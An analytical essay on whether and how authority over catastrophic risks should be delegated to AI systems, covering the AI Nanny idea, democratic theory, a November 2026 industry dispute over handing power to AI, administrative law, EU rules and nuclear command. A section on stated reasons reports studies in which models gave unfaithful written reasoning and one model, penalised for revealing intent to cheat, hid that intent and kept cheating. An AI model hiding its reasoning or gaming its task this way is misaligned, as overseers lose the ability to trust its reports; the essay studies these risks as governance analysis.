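Bostrom made a different argument, for much stronger government, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). The hypothesis is that some level of technology will almost certainly devastate civilisation unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". As quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, this condition consists of limited preventive policing, limited global governance and a population with diverse motives. In one of his scenarios, "easy nukes", individuals can make weapons of mass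 destruction from common materials.

A hypothetical example shows why ordinary policing wouldn't be enough. If one person in 10 million would use such a weapon, a world of 8 billion people would have 800 such people. Police who stopped 99 per cent of them would still miss eight on average. To have a 50 per cent chance of stopping all 800, they would need about a 99.91 per cent chance of stopping each one.

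The Next Web (2019) lists Bostrom's four possible responses: restricting technological development, ensuring that no large population has the usual range of human motives, establishing extremely effective preventive policing, and establishing effective global governance. Bostrom thinks a general solution would require much more of the last two. Cremer and Kemp describe his idea of a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones that everyone might have to wear. State employees would monitor the tags and could send drones or police, while an AI system watched the employees for misuse. People would still make the decisions, but most people would be under surveillance.

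Bostrom claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false. Cremer and Kemp reply that there is little or no evidence that mass surveillance has prevented terrorist attacks in the United States. They add that powerful states, military industries and large technology companies create most of the hazards in question and often control the surveillance too.

### If survival comes first

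Goertzel's proposal relies on the instrumental argument that a way of making decisions should be judged by its results. Nobody can vote, worship or own anything after humanity is extinct, so every other right depends on survival. On this view, society should use whichever procedure best secures survival, even if citizens lose their say.

Governments have already acted on something like this argument. Cremer and Kemp point out that the threat of sudden nuclear war led the United States to give the president sole power to launch a nuclear attack. The writer Elaine Scarry calls this arrangement a "thermonuclear monarchy". Cremer and Kemp think it made the country less democratic without necessarily making it safer.

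The fact that every right depends on survival does not show that survival takes priority over every right. Every right also depends on food, but people don't conclude from this that nutrition experts should govern. People accept a small risk of death for the sake of freedom whenever they drive to see a friend. Whether a loss of freedom is worthwhile depends on how much it improves safety.

Suppose, then, that a system has been proven to halve the risk of human extinction this century, but nobody can follow its reasons. One day it orders universities to stop teaching a branch of chemistry, and the next it orders a million people to leave their city. If the risk was 10 per cent, halving it saves 400 million of today's 8 billion people in expectation. If the risk was 1 in 10,000, halving it saves 400,000. The first benefit is very hard to refuse. (No real system could easily earn such a proof.)

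If parliament believed the proof, it could get most of the benefit by voting for the orders itself, without transferring any authority. The transfer makes a difference only where parliament would reject an order or take too long to approve it. Suppose every order contributes equally and parliament blocks a tenth of them. The system then reduces a 10 per cent risk to 5.5 per cent instead of 5. That half a percentage point amounts to 40 million lives in expectation, which a supporter of the transfer could reasonably call a terrible loss to accept for a principle. The loss would be even greater if parliament tended to block the most important orders.

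But the proof applies to the orders as a whole and doesn't show that each one is necessary. A different set of orders might reduce the risk almost as much without emptying a city, but nobody could find out, because nobody can follow the system's reasons. People do accept treatments that doctors can't fully explain, such as general anaesthetics, but unlike the city's residents, they can refuse.

### What makes an expert the boss

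The philosopher David Estlund accepts that some people know better than others what a government should do, but in *Democratic Authority* (2008) he denies that this gives them any right to rule: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor, for example, may know that her neighbour should stop smoking, but she has no right to order him to.

Estlund holds that a government may force people to obey only if its authority has a justification acceptable to every reasonable point of view. Reasonable people disagree about who the political experts are, so rule by experts fails this test. Results still matter to him, since his own defence of democracy depends partly on its tendency to make better decisions than chance would.

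His objection is weaker against the system in the thought experiment, because the proof would show that the system was an expert on extinction. Reasonable people could all accept that it halved the risk. They would still disagree about how much liberty and wealth to give up for that, and the proof doesn't show that the system has any special knowledge of the answer.

In *The threat of algocracy*, Danaher (2016) adapts Estlund's argument to public decisions that rely on algorithms. He worries that these systems give people fewer opportunities to take part in decisions and to understand them, which threatens the legitimacy of the process even if the results are good. He sets aside concerns about privacy and data protection.

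He considers both resistance, which means opposing the use of such systems, and accommodation, which means finding ways for people to keep up with them, perhaps by enhancing human abilities. He doubts that either will succeed without endangering other things people value in collective decisions.

Most citizens can't follow a central bank's reasoning either, but other economists can, and they can publish their criticisms. No human expert could follow and criticize the reasoning of the system in the thought experiment. Danaher's objection is therefore strongest against systems that independent experts can't check, and it barely applies to a budget formula that anyone can read.

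Supporters of a transfer can reply that parliaments also impose risks on people who never agreed to them. A country with unsafe virus laboratories endangers foreigners and future generations, who have no vote there. Cremer and Kemp say that policies to reduce risk should await the approval of the people who will bear it, and by that standard no national parliament has full authority over a global danger. This is a good reason for international agreements, but not for giving authority to a machine, because foreigners and future generations did not choose the machine either.

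### Whose idea of a catastrophe

The thought experiment concerns extinction, which almost everyone wants to avoid. As Cremer and Kemp argue, people agree much less about the other outcomes that count as existential catastrophes. Bostrom's definition, for example, includes permanently stopping short of technological maturity, roughly the highest feasible level of productivity and control over nature.

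An automated guardian's decisions would depend on how catastrophe was defined for it. If permanently ending some kinds of research were the surest way to keep everyone alive, a system that aimed only to prevent extinction might do it at once. A system that used Bostrom's definition, which also covers the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, could classify the same policy as a catastrophe. Whoever wrote the definition would therefore have decided a major political question about technology before the system was switched on.

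Cremer and Kemp therefore want citizens to deliberate about these choices. They argue that humanity's future is a shared project, that diverse groups reason better than small groups of experts, and that democracies restrain extreme measures because voters are unlikely to accept policies that could kill many of them.

The claim that diverse groups reason better is disputed. Condorcet's jury theorem shows how much a group's accuracy depends on the competence of each voter. If 10,001 people vote independently on a question with two answers, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time when each voter has a 51 per cent chance of being right, but only about 2 per cent of the time when each has a 49 per cent chance. Real voters influence one another, and nobody has measured their competence on existential risk.

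### Equal votes behind the veil of ignorance

Porter and Gibbons, in *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, doubt that voters are competent enough and ask whether justice requires democracy. They start from the theory of the American philosopher John Rawls, who imagined people, called "the parties", choosing the principles of their society behind a "veil of ignorance". The parties know general facts about politics and psychology but not their own place in society or which generation they belong to. Rawls argued that they would guarantee everyone equal basic liberties, including equal political liberty, meaning an equal right to vote and equal access to public office.

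Porter and Gibbons's argument against this guarantee has three premises.

1. The parties would care greatly about reducing existential risk.
2. It is doubtful that democracy always minimises that risk.
3. Nobody currently knows which political system would.

The first premise follows from Rawls's veil of ignorance. People who didn't know which generation they belonged to would want all earlier generations to have protected the later ones. Rawls also thought that meeting basic needs takes priority over the equal liberties, because people can't use those liberties until their basic needs are met. Porter and Gibbons cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that existential risk over the next century is about 1 in 6.

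Porter and Gibbons base their second premise on three weaknesses of democracy. Most people have little reason to become well informed, because one vote rarely changes an election. For the same reason, they have little reason to give up irrational political beliefs that they enjoy or that their friends share. Elections also reward politicians for providing short-term benefits. The evidence on this last point is more mixed than Porter and Gibbons suggest, since most of the Americans whom Gilens and colleagues surveyed preferred disaster prevention to disaster relief.

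The third premise reflects how few of the possible systems of government anyone has tried. For example, a country might reduce the political influence of uninformed voters or choose its legislators by lot.

They conclude that the parties have reason to reject democracy as a requirement of justice and adopt "political experimentalism", which would permit societies to try some non-democratic systems. The experiments must still respect all of Rawls's other requirements, such as freedom of conscience and fair equality of opportunity. Existential risk gives the parties a reason to drop the democratic requirement, but other considerations might outweigh that reason.

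Rawls allowed unequal liberty only if it benefited those who had less of it. Porter and Gibbons argue that people could accept having less political power in return for better protection of their lives and other liberties. They also note that Rawls let each country choose between private property and socialism according to its circumstances.

One objection is that today's democracies generally perform better than today's non-democracies. Porter and Gibbons reply that this may be due to liberal institutions rather than elections. They add that most existing non-democracies are authoritarian, so their record is weak evidence of how an untried liberal non-democracy would perform.

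This is fair, but the second premise is very easy to satisfy, because probably no institution *always* minimises existential risk. Similar reasoning could give the parties some reason to drop other liberties, and Porter and Gibbons acknowledge that further revisions might follow. They also leave aside what they call Rawls's most important argument for equal political liberty, which concerns self-respect. When the state gives a citizen's vote less weight, it tells him that his judgement matters less. The main question is whether that outweighs a possible gain in safety, and Porter and Gibbons don't try to settle it.

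The argument also gives little support to an AI guardian, which Porter and Gibbons don't propose. A country could choose one chamber of its legislature by lot for ten years, compare the results with those of its neighbours, and then change back. Even that would test only how well the chamber made long-term decisions in general, since nobody can learn by waiting for an existential catastrophe. A Nanny that controlled the whole world would have no neighbours to compare it with, and people might be unable to end the experiment. Its surveillance would probably also violate some liberties that Porter and Gibbons want to keep.

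### The dispute of November 2026

AI companies argued publicly about these questions in November 2026. On 25 November, the news site Axios reported that some people at Anthropic thought humanity might eventually need to leave certain decisions to superintelligent systems, according to CIOL's *Dario Amodei Defends Human Control Over AI, Rejects Surrendering Decision-Making to Machines*. According to Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*, Axios's unnamed sources described a consensus among some employees associated with Amodei, the chief executive, that people will and should hand over authority safely instead of fighting to keep it.

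An Anthropic spokesperson disputed this, saying that Amodei had consistently supported human supervision and that the company trains Claude to preserve human control. Even if the sources were right about some employees, the company may not have adopted the view.

In a post that NDTV Profit reproduced in full, Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. He wrote that advocates of autocracy have claimed since ancient times that it makes better and faster decisions. He doubted the claim, but said that even if it were true, it wouldn't justify giving up self-determination. He wrote that this argument "applies word for word against governance by AI".

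He also distinguished between governing people and automating tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He thought automation would save many lives but might need limits in some areas, such as the use of AI to build its own successors. He didn't think any single decision-maker should set all of those limits.

Some of his earlier remarks sound more favourable to a handover. In a February interview with the New York Times, he said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*. In late 2024 he predicted that AI systems "will be the leaders" and would order people around. His November post addressed neither remark. The 2024 remark was a prediction rather than a wish, and the February remark is consistent with his distinction if he meant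 tasks such as driving.

The distinction between performing a task and governing is hardest to apply to catastrophic risks, because many of the tasks involved are also acts of government. A program that managed an epidemic would both analyse virus samples and decide who may leave home, and its analysis might leave officials with only one realistic choice.

Executives at rival companies also opposed a handover. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people "to have the agency over the future". He called it "a terrible sales pitch" to offer people a cure for cancer in exchange for their control and voice. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI".

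Both sides had commercial rivalries. Amodei accused some AI executives of repeating slogans about human control while selling products much like Anthropic's. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) thought the criticism came largely from OpenAI and said Amodei's denial matched his public record. The closest thing to an exception Mowshowitz found was a slide from a 2023 Anthropic presentation.

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Axios that belief in a handover, which he calls the "silent consensus", was "extraordinarily common" in AI safety circles, though not everyone who held it thought a handover would be good. In a personal essay on his site, Hyperdimensional, he imagines companies whose AI systems work better without human managers. Competition would push owners to remove the managers, and governments might follow. Each decision could be sensible and no machine would have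 to rebel, but people would gradually lose control of their civilisation.

Ball rejects this future. Like Estlund, he denies that superior judgement confers authority, and says that having a wiser neighbour doesn't make him less of a citizen. But he concedes that it is hard to describe how people would stay in control alongside vastly more intelligent machines.

Mowshowitz claims that no AI company has solved this problem. He summarises the industry's position as "The Plan is No Plan", meaning that most companies know a handover is unwanted but have no better plan and hope to think of one. He discusses researcher Boaz Barak's proposal to use AI monitoring to keep people in control and trustworthy AI systems ahead of untrustworthy ones. He thinks even this would require limiting the pace of progress, and Barak doesn't know a good way to do that.

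If Mowshowitz is right, a handover may be hard to avoid once superintelligent AI exists. That would not make the handover legitimate, any more than a coup is legitimate because nobody could stop it. It also wouldn't follow that a health ministry must hand its quarantine powers to the systems available now.

### Consent, scope and the right to revoke

People can agree in advance to accept a decision they can't predict, as two companies do when they take a dispute to an arbitrator. A parliament or a referendum could approve an automated system in the same way. But if Goertzel's Nanny ruled for 200 years, nobody who had agreed to it would be alive for roughly the last century. One country's voters also can't consent on behalf of another's. John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that a legislature can't transfer its lawmaking power to anyone else, because the people entrusted that power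 to it alone.

People can consent more meaningfully to a narrow delegation because they know what they are agreeing to. The delegation should limit the system's actions as well as its purpose. A mandate to "prevent pandemics" has a single purpose but could justify closing any school, border or laboratory. An instruction to "release up to $50 million for testing if virus levels in wastewater triple" specifies the action, the spending limit and the trigger, so the legislature makes the contested choices in advance.

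A standing right to revoke the system's authority lets later generations reconsider the decision. It also gives people who lost the original vote a reason to accept the result, since they can try to reverse it. The right means little if people depend on the system too much to revoke its authority. It also works poorly when voters can't see the system's effects, since they might abolish a system that was preventing catastrophes or keep one that was making them more likely.

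These three conditions could make many modest delegations legitimate. A formula for pandemic spending is an ordinary law that a later parliament can repeal. A sensor that stops trains before an earthquake takes very little authority from anyone, and almost every passenger would agree to it. A program that places testing stations from a fixed list needs somewhat more supervision because it might neglect some districts. But officials can see where the stations are and move them.

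An automatic quarantine is harder to justify. It could be legitimate if a law set the conditions in advance, each order expired after a few days unless officials renewed it, and people could challenge it in court. The case for automating a permanent ban on a line of research is weaker, since there is usually time to debate the ban and people disagree about what the research is worth. Automating a missile launch would be even less legitimate, because most of the victims would never have consented and revoking the system's authority afterwards would not undo their deaths.

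The AI Nanny fails all three conditions because it has an open-ended mandate, binds people who never agreed to it and can't be dismissed. Someone could still consistently hold that 40 million expected lives matter more than a parliament's right to block an order, but that position depends on a proof that no existing system has. Without that proof, citizens would give up their authority to a system they might be unable to remove, for a benefit that nobody could verify.

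## Legal and policy rules for delegation

American judges have spent about a century deciding when Congress may hand power to expert agencies that it can't fully supervise. An agency usually knows more than Congress and may want something different, a problem much like the one facing anyone who gives authority to an automated system. Caputo takes five rules from the resulting administrative law and asks how they would apply to AI.

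### Five rules for expert agencies

When Congress delegates power to an agency, it must give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Supreme Court introduced the phrase in 1928, when it upheld a law that let the president adjust tariffs to equalise American and foreign production costs. The rule is meant to stop Congress from giving away its power, and the blame that goes with it, without making any choice of its own. It is weak in practice, since the Court has struck down laws on this ground only in 1935 and has accepted instructions as vague as regulating in the public interest.

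Congress must also be explicit when it gives an agency power over questions of great economic or political importance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court ruled that the Environmental Protection Agency couldn't use a general power over emissions to shift the country's electricity generation away from coal. The rule keeps agencies from claiming vast new powers under old statutes, though critics say it lets judges block any policy they consider major. In 2024 the Court stopped deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. An AI system with a vague mandate raises the same concern, since it might have to decide how far its own authority extends.

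Under the 1947 ruling in *SEC v. Chenery*, courts judge an agency's decision by the reasons the agency gave at the time and can't uphold it on a better argument that its lawyers think of later. Officials therefore have to find good reasons before they act.

Courts check an agency's reasons for a decision against the record of evidence. In 1981 the federal traffic-safety agency scrapped a rule that required airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars, arguing that people would detach the belts. The Supreme Court overturned the decision in 1983 because the agency had not considered the obvious option of requiring airbags alone. The judges could identify that omission without working out how many lives airbags would save.

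An agency that makes a rule must normally publish a draft, invite comments and answer the important ones. In 1977 an appeals court refused to enforce a Food and Drug Administration rule on heating smoked whitefish to prevent botulism, because the agency had not disclosed its scientific data or answered the objection that the required temperatures would make the fish unsaleable. Public comment brings in facts that may be known only to the people affected, and gives the losing side a hearing.

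### Setting a threshold for AI safety tests

In Caputo's main example, an AI company has to decide when a model needs a full safety evaluation. An AI system researches the question and proposes a threshold. The five rules set out what the company would need to do.

Suppose a company tells an automated system to set the threshold for testing AI models low enough that the company tests every model before that model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. That instruction is an intelligible principle, unlike "manage our risks sensibly." The system proposes a full evaluation whenever a model's training has used four times as much computing power as the last evaluated model's. It has to give its reasons and evidence before anyone adopts the proposal. Reviewers then look for anything the proposal leaves out, such as improvements after training that make a model more capable without using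 much computing power. Outside scientists comment, and a named executive accepts or rejects the result.

Caputo also suggests that "critical risk thresholds" may be too important to leave to AI without close human instruction. This is compatible with his example if the thresholds serve different purposes. Setting a testing threshold too low wastes some staff time, but a threshold for acceptable danger exposes people outside the company to risk, which makes it more like a major question.

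The comparison with agencies is imperfect because the executive who approves the threshold works for the company that pays for the tests, whereas a court has no stake in an agency's decision. Someone outside the company would have to do the court's job. Caputo calls his analysis preliminary and acknowledges that administrative law doesn't fit many of the problems in AI governance.

### Machine learning in existing doctrine

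*Regulating by Robot* (Coglianese and Lehr, 2017) concluded that government agencies could use machine learning comfortably within existing law. One reason it gives is that a machine-learning program needs a mathematically specified objective to run, and this is usually far more precise than the instructions in a statute. *Administrative Law in the Automated State* (Coglianese, 2021) adds that the mathematical properties of algorithms might make them more faithful agents of democratic institutions than officials are. Coglianese and Lehr still want officials to preserve ways to engage empathetically with the public.

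The argument from precision is strongest for programs that predict a single stated quantity, and weaker for language models that take instructions in ordinary words. A precise objective can also be wrong, for example if a pandemic program's objective counts deaths but gives no weight to freedom.

A court can use existing rules to stop a bad system even if the judge doesn't understand it. Arkansas and Idaho replaced nurses with algorithms to decide how much home care disabled people needed, and some people lost 20 to 50 per cent of their care overnight, according to Ramos and Stojmenova Duh. They say nobody, including its creators, could fully explain how the Arkansas algorithm worked. In 2018 a state judge blocked it because the state had not given the public proper notice. The ruling came about two years after Arkansas adopted the algorithm, which would be much too late for a decision that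 could cause a catastrophe.

### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

The requirement to give reasons is the hardest to apply to AI. It does not always work for people either. In 2019 the Supreme Court blocked the government from adding a citizenship question to the census. The commerce secretary had said the question would help enforce voting rights, but documents showed that he had wanted it before he looked for a justification.

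A language model can give a false explanation without leaving any such documents. It generates an explanation as it generates any other text, and the explanation may not describe the computation that produced the decision. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a model's written reasoning doesn't always match its internal state, citing a 2023 study by Miles Turpin and colleagues. In one of its experiments, the researchers gave models example questions whose correct answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions and wrote plausible arguments for it, almost never mentioning the pattern.

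Models that reason at length before answering have the same problem. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic slipped hints into questions. When the models used a hint to reach their answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek's R1 about 39 per cent. Both models are now old, and newer ones may mention hints more often.

Enforcing the rule could make matters worse. In another 2025 experiment, OpenAI penalised a model whenever its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat on a task. The model learned to hide the intention and kept cheating. Training a model to satisfy a court or regulator might have a similar result.

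Caputo is more hopeful, and thinks that monitoring a model's reasoning and studying its internal workings could eventually give a better guarantee than courts get from human agencies. Auditors can already check a stated reason by running repeated tests. Suppose a system says it recommended closing a border because of the number of cases. If an auditor cuts that number by 90 per cent and the system still recommends closure in 99 of 100 runs, the number of cases wasn't decisive. To find out what was, the auditor has to guess which other facts to change.

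A fixed trigger avoids the problem entirely, because the published rule is the complete explanation of what it does.

### Agents that hire other agents

An AI agent may pass parts of its work to other agents. For example, an agent told by a health ministry to contain an outbreak could give the data analysis to a second agent, which gives the cleaning of hospital records to a third that the ministry doesn't know about. If each handover preserves the ministry's intention 95 per cent of the time, five handovers preserve it only about 77 per cent of the time. Tomašev and colleagues point out that today's agents tend to comply with any request that doesn't trigger a safety filter, so a misunderstanding can pass down the chain unquestioned.

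Under one proposal, an agent that delegates part of its task would pass on only the permissions that part requires. The third agent in a chain, for example, could read hospital records but not order a closure. Each agent would check the work of the agent it delegated to and be accountable for it. If an agent began to behave suspiciously, the system would cancel its permissions all along the chain.

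Tomašev and colleagues also propose "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the delegation chain or stop and ask a human for fresh authority. Accepting liability makes sense for a botched translation but makes little sense for a catastrophe, because the agent's owner can't lose more than it owns, however large the damage. For dangerous tasks, the agent should have to stop and ask. But if it asks too often, they warn, people will start approving requests out of habit.

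American courts apply a similar rule to human agencies. They generally presume that an agency may delegate decisions to its own staff, but not to outsiders unless Congress has agreed.

### European rules on human oversight

European law relies more on keeping a person involved. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the person explicitly consents, if the decision is necessary for a contract, or if European or national law authorises the decision with suitable safeguards. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. This made it harder to avoid the article by having an official approve the output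 as a formality.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including many used in public benefits, border control and critical infrastructure. Designers must build these systems so that people can understand their limits, watch for automation bias, disregard their output and stop them. The EU has postponed this duty from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026).

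Article 22 of the GDPR and Article 14 of the EU AI Act are binding law, but they leave out much of what matters for catastrophic risk. Article 22 protects individuals from fully automated decisions about them, so it probably doesn't cover a border closure that applies to everyone. The AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and it isn't meant to cover fixed rules written entirely by people, such as a seismic trigger. Where Article 14 applies, it requires human oversight, but much of the evidence suggests that human overseers often miss a machine's errors.

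### The Emirates' plan for AI agents in government

On 23 April 2026 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, announced a plan to move half of government sectors and services to AI agents within two years, "for autonomous execution and decision-making". Ministers would be assessed partly on how quickly they adopted the technology, according to *Mohammed bin Rashid reveals new UAE government framework to deploy Agentic AI* (2026), a report by the state news agency WAM.

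Ramos and Stojmenova Duh call the plan reckless. They argue that an AI agent can harm thousands of people before anyone notices, that a long series of automated steps hides the cause, and that citizens then have to prove the machine wrong. They consider speed of adoption a vendor's measure of success. Judging ministers on speed also creates the kind of incentive that delegation is supposed to remove, because it gives them a reason to hand over decisions that ought to stay with people.

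Most of the work since April has been preparation. The first phase consisted of training staff, assessing government services and choosing where to start, according to Novinata.bg's *ОАЕ разширяват използването на Agentic AI в държавното управление*. In September the government unveiled a Cabinet AI Advisor made up of 32 specialised assistants. According to The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE* (2026), they analyse proposed policies and monitor how ministries carry out decisions, but only make recommendations to ministers.

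On 25 November the UAE Cabinet approved a full strategy and FedAI, a shared platform on which federal bodies can build and run agents. The targets include training 80,000 employees, halving the time that government operations take and improving the accuracy of outputs by 90 per cent (WAM, *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge*, 2026). None of these targets measures how quickly someone can get a wrong decision reversed. On 27 November the government named the first 17 companies and organisations to join the platform (Gokulan, *UAE's next AI leap*, 2026).

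The official language has become more cautious. An August workshop for federal officials used the slogan "Human leads, AI enables", according to *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026). The November strategy no longer refers to autonomous decision-making, but to models "supported by" AI agents. This may be only a change of wording, but it makes the 50 per cent target much easier to meet. In Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*, Mohamed Roushdy, an information chief at a finance company, said that 50 per cent is achievable if AI-assisted services count, but that trust, governance and accountability still limited fully autonomous decisions in complex areas.

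### What "human control" of nuclear weapons covers

Governments have made several commitments to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. These commitments differ in how much of the process people must control, and none is an enforceable international ban.

| Commitment | What it covers | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| US-China statement, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Political statement |
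| US defence act for fiscal 2025, section 1638 | Nuclear safeguards, including human action to carry out the president's decisions | Enacted, but as a statement of policy |
| French and British policy | All actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions | National policy |
| UN resolution 80/23, December 2025 | Whole command, control and communications systems | Recommendation |

The US-China statement is the narrowest. It would allow a president to have six minutes to approve a machine's only recommendation, because the president would still be making the decision. The French and British wording also covers the actions that inform a decision, including those that produce the warnings and analysis a leader sees.

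Under the policy Congress set out in the fiscal 2025 defence act, AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions, as quoted in the Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment*. The automatic mode that Lowther and McGiffin proposed seems to conflict with this policy, since nobody would act after the attack was detected. But Congress wrote only what "should" happen and set no penalty. The fiscal 2026 act set up a Pentagon committee to develop policy on advanced AI, and drafts of the fiscal 2027 act contain provisions on autonomous weapons, according to LawAI, a legal research institute.

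The broadest text is the UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, adopted on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The Assembly "demands" human control and oversight of nuclear command systems and urges nuclear-armed states to declare that these systems will not start decisions on nuclear use by themselves. Such resolutions do not bind states.

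*Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) reports that none of the nuclear-weapon states voted for the UN General Assembly resolution. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States voted against it. The United States had objected to a companion resolution on military AI as a step towards centralised global control of the technology. The votes suggest that these governments want to define human control for themselves. They don't mean that the governments want machines to launch missiles, since several have promised the opposite. The Assembly put the subject on the agenda for its next session, which opened in September 2026.

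### Four decisions compared

The legal rules mostly concern how a principal should delegate, but whether it should delegate at all depends on the decision. The table compares four decisions by speed and by criteria similar to those Tomašev and colleagues list for delegated tasks.

| Decision | Time available | Can sensors or tests measure the danger? | Cost of a false alarm | Can people undo it? | Dispute over values |
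|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop a train in an earthquake | Seconds | Yes, directly | A delay | Yes, within hours | Almost none |
| Halt an AI training run | Usually days | Only through proxies | Idle computers | Yes, from a saved copy | Over where to set the threshold |
| Close borders in an epidemic | Days | Partly and late | Lost trade, separated families | Partly | Strong |
| Retaliate with nuclear weapons | Perhaps minutes | Poorly before impact | Nuclear war | No | Extreme |

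**Stopping a train.** A fixed trigger should have full authority to brake without anyone's approval. Engineers can review the threshold after each activation. The main worry is that stopping may expose the train to another danger, such as an approaching tsunami on a low stretch of coast. The trigger should therefore control only the braking, and the crew should decide whether to move the train or evacuate it.

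A trigger could pause training automatically when a model crosses a set threshold, with people deciding whether to resume. If idle computers cost $10 million a day, a three-day halt costs $30 million. Even if only 1 alarm in 100 is real, halting for every alarm is worthwhile if the halt for the real one prevents more than $3 billion of harm. The outside body that runs the tests should also have to approve the restart, because otherwise the company could resume within an hour.

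The strongest reason to doubt this arrangement is that it may stop only the most careful developer. Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its pledge to pause. No agreement yet binds every leading developer to such a trigger.

The public disagrees about how much freedom and trade to give up for safety, and closing a border by mistake does real damage. A trigger should therefore require an official to decide whether to close the border, rather than close it automatically. When agreed indicators cross a threshold, the health minister would have 24 hours to close the border or publish reasons for keeping it open. An AI system could prepare the evidence. The first alert would have to be confidential, because otherwise travellers would have up to a day to rush across the border before it closed.

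This rule still leaves the decision to a minister, and ministers' hesitation was the reason to consider delegation. The minister could publish a weak excuse while the infection spreads, though the delay would at least be public. A country whose ministers had repeatedly waited too long could reasonably go further and let the trigger itself impose a temporary closure.

No automated system should have authority to launch a retaliatory nuclear strike. Software can compare sensor readings and help officers spot a false alarm, provided they can also see the original data.

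The best argument against this verdict is that automatic retaliation could deter a surprise attack. Suppose it halved the yearly chance of an attack from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. If an accidental war is as bad as a deliberate one, the system is worth having only if it launches by mistake less than once in 2,000 years. The United States had four serious false alarms in the eighteen months from January 1979. At that rate, the system's chance of launching on any one false alarm would have to be below about 1 in 5,300, and nobody could test it well enough to confirm that.

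Automation would also add little deterrence for the United States, whose submarines could retaliate anyway. A country with a small arsenal and no such submarines has more to gain from an automatic response, but it is likely to have fewer satellites and radars to check whether a warning is real.
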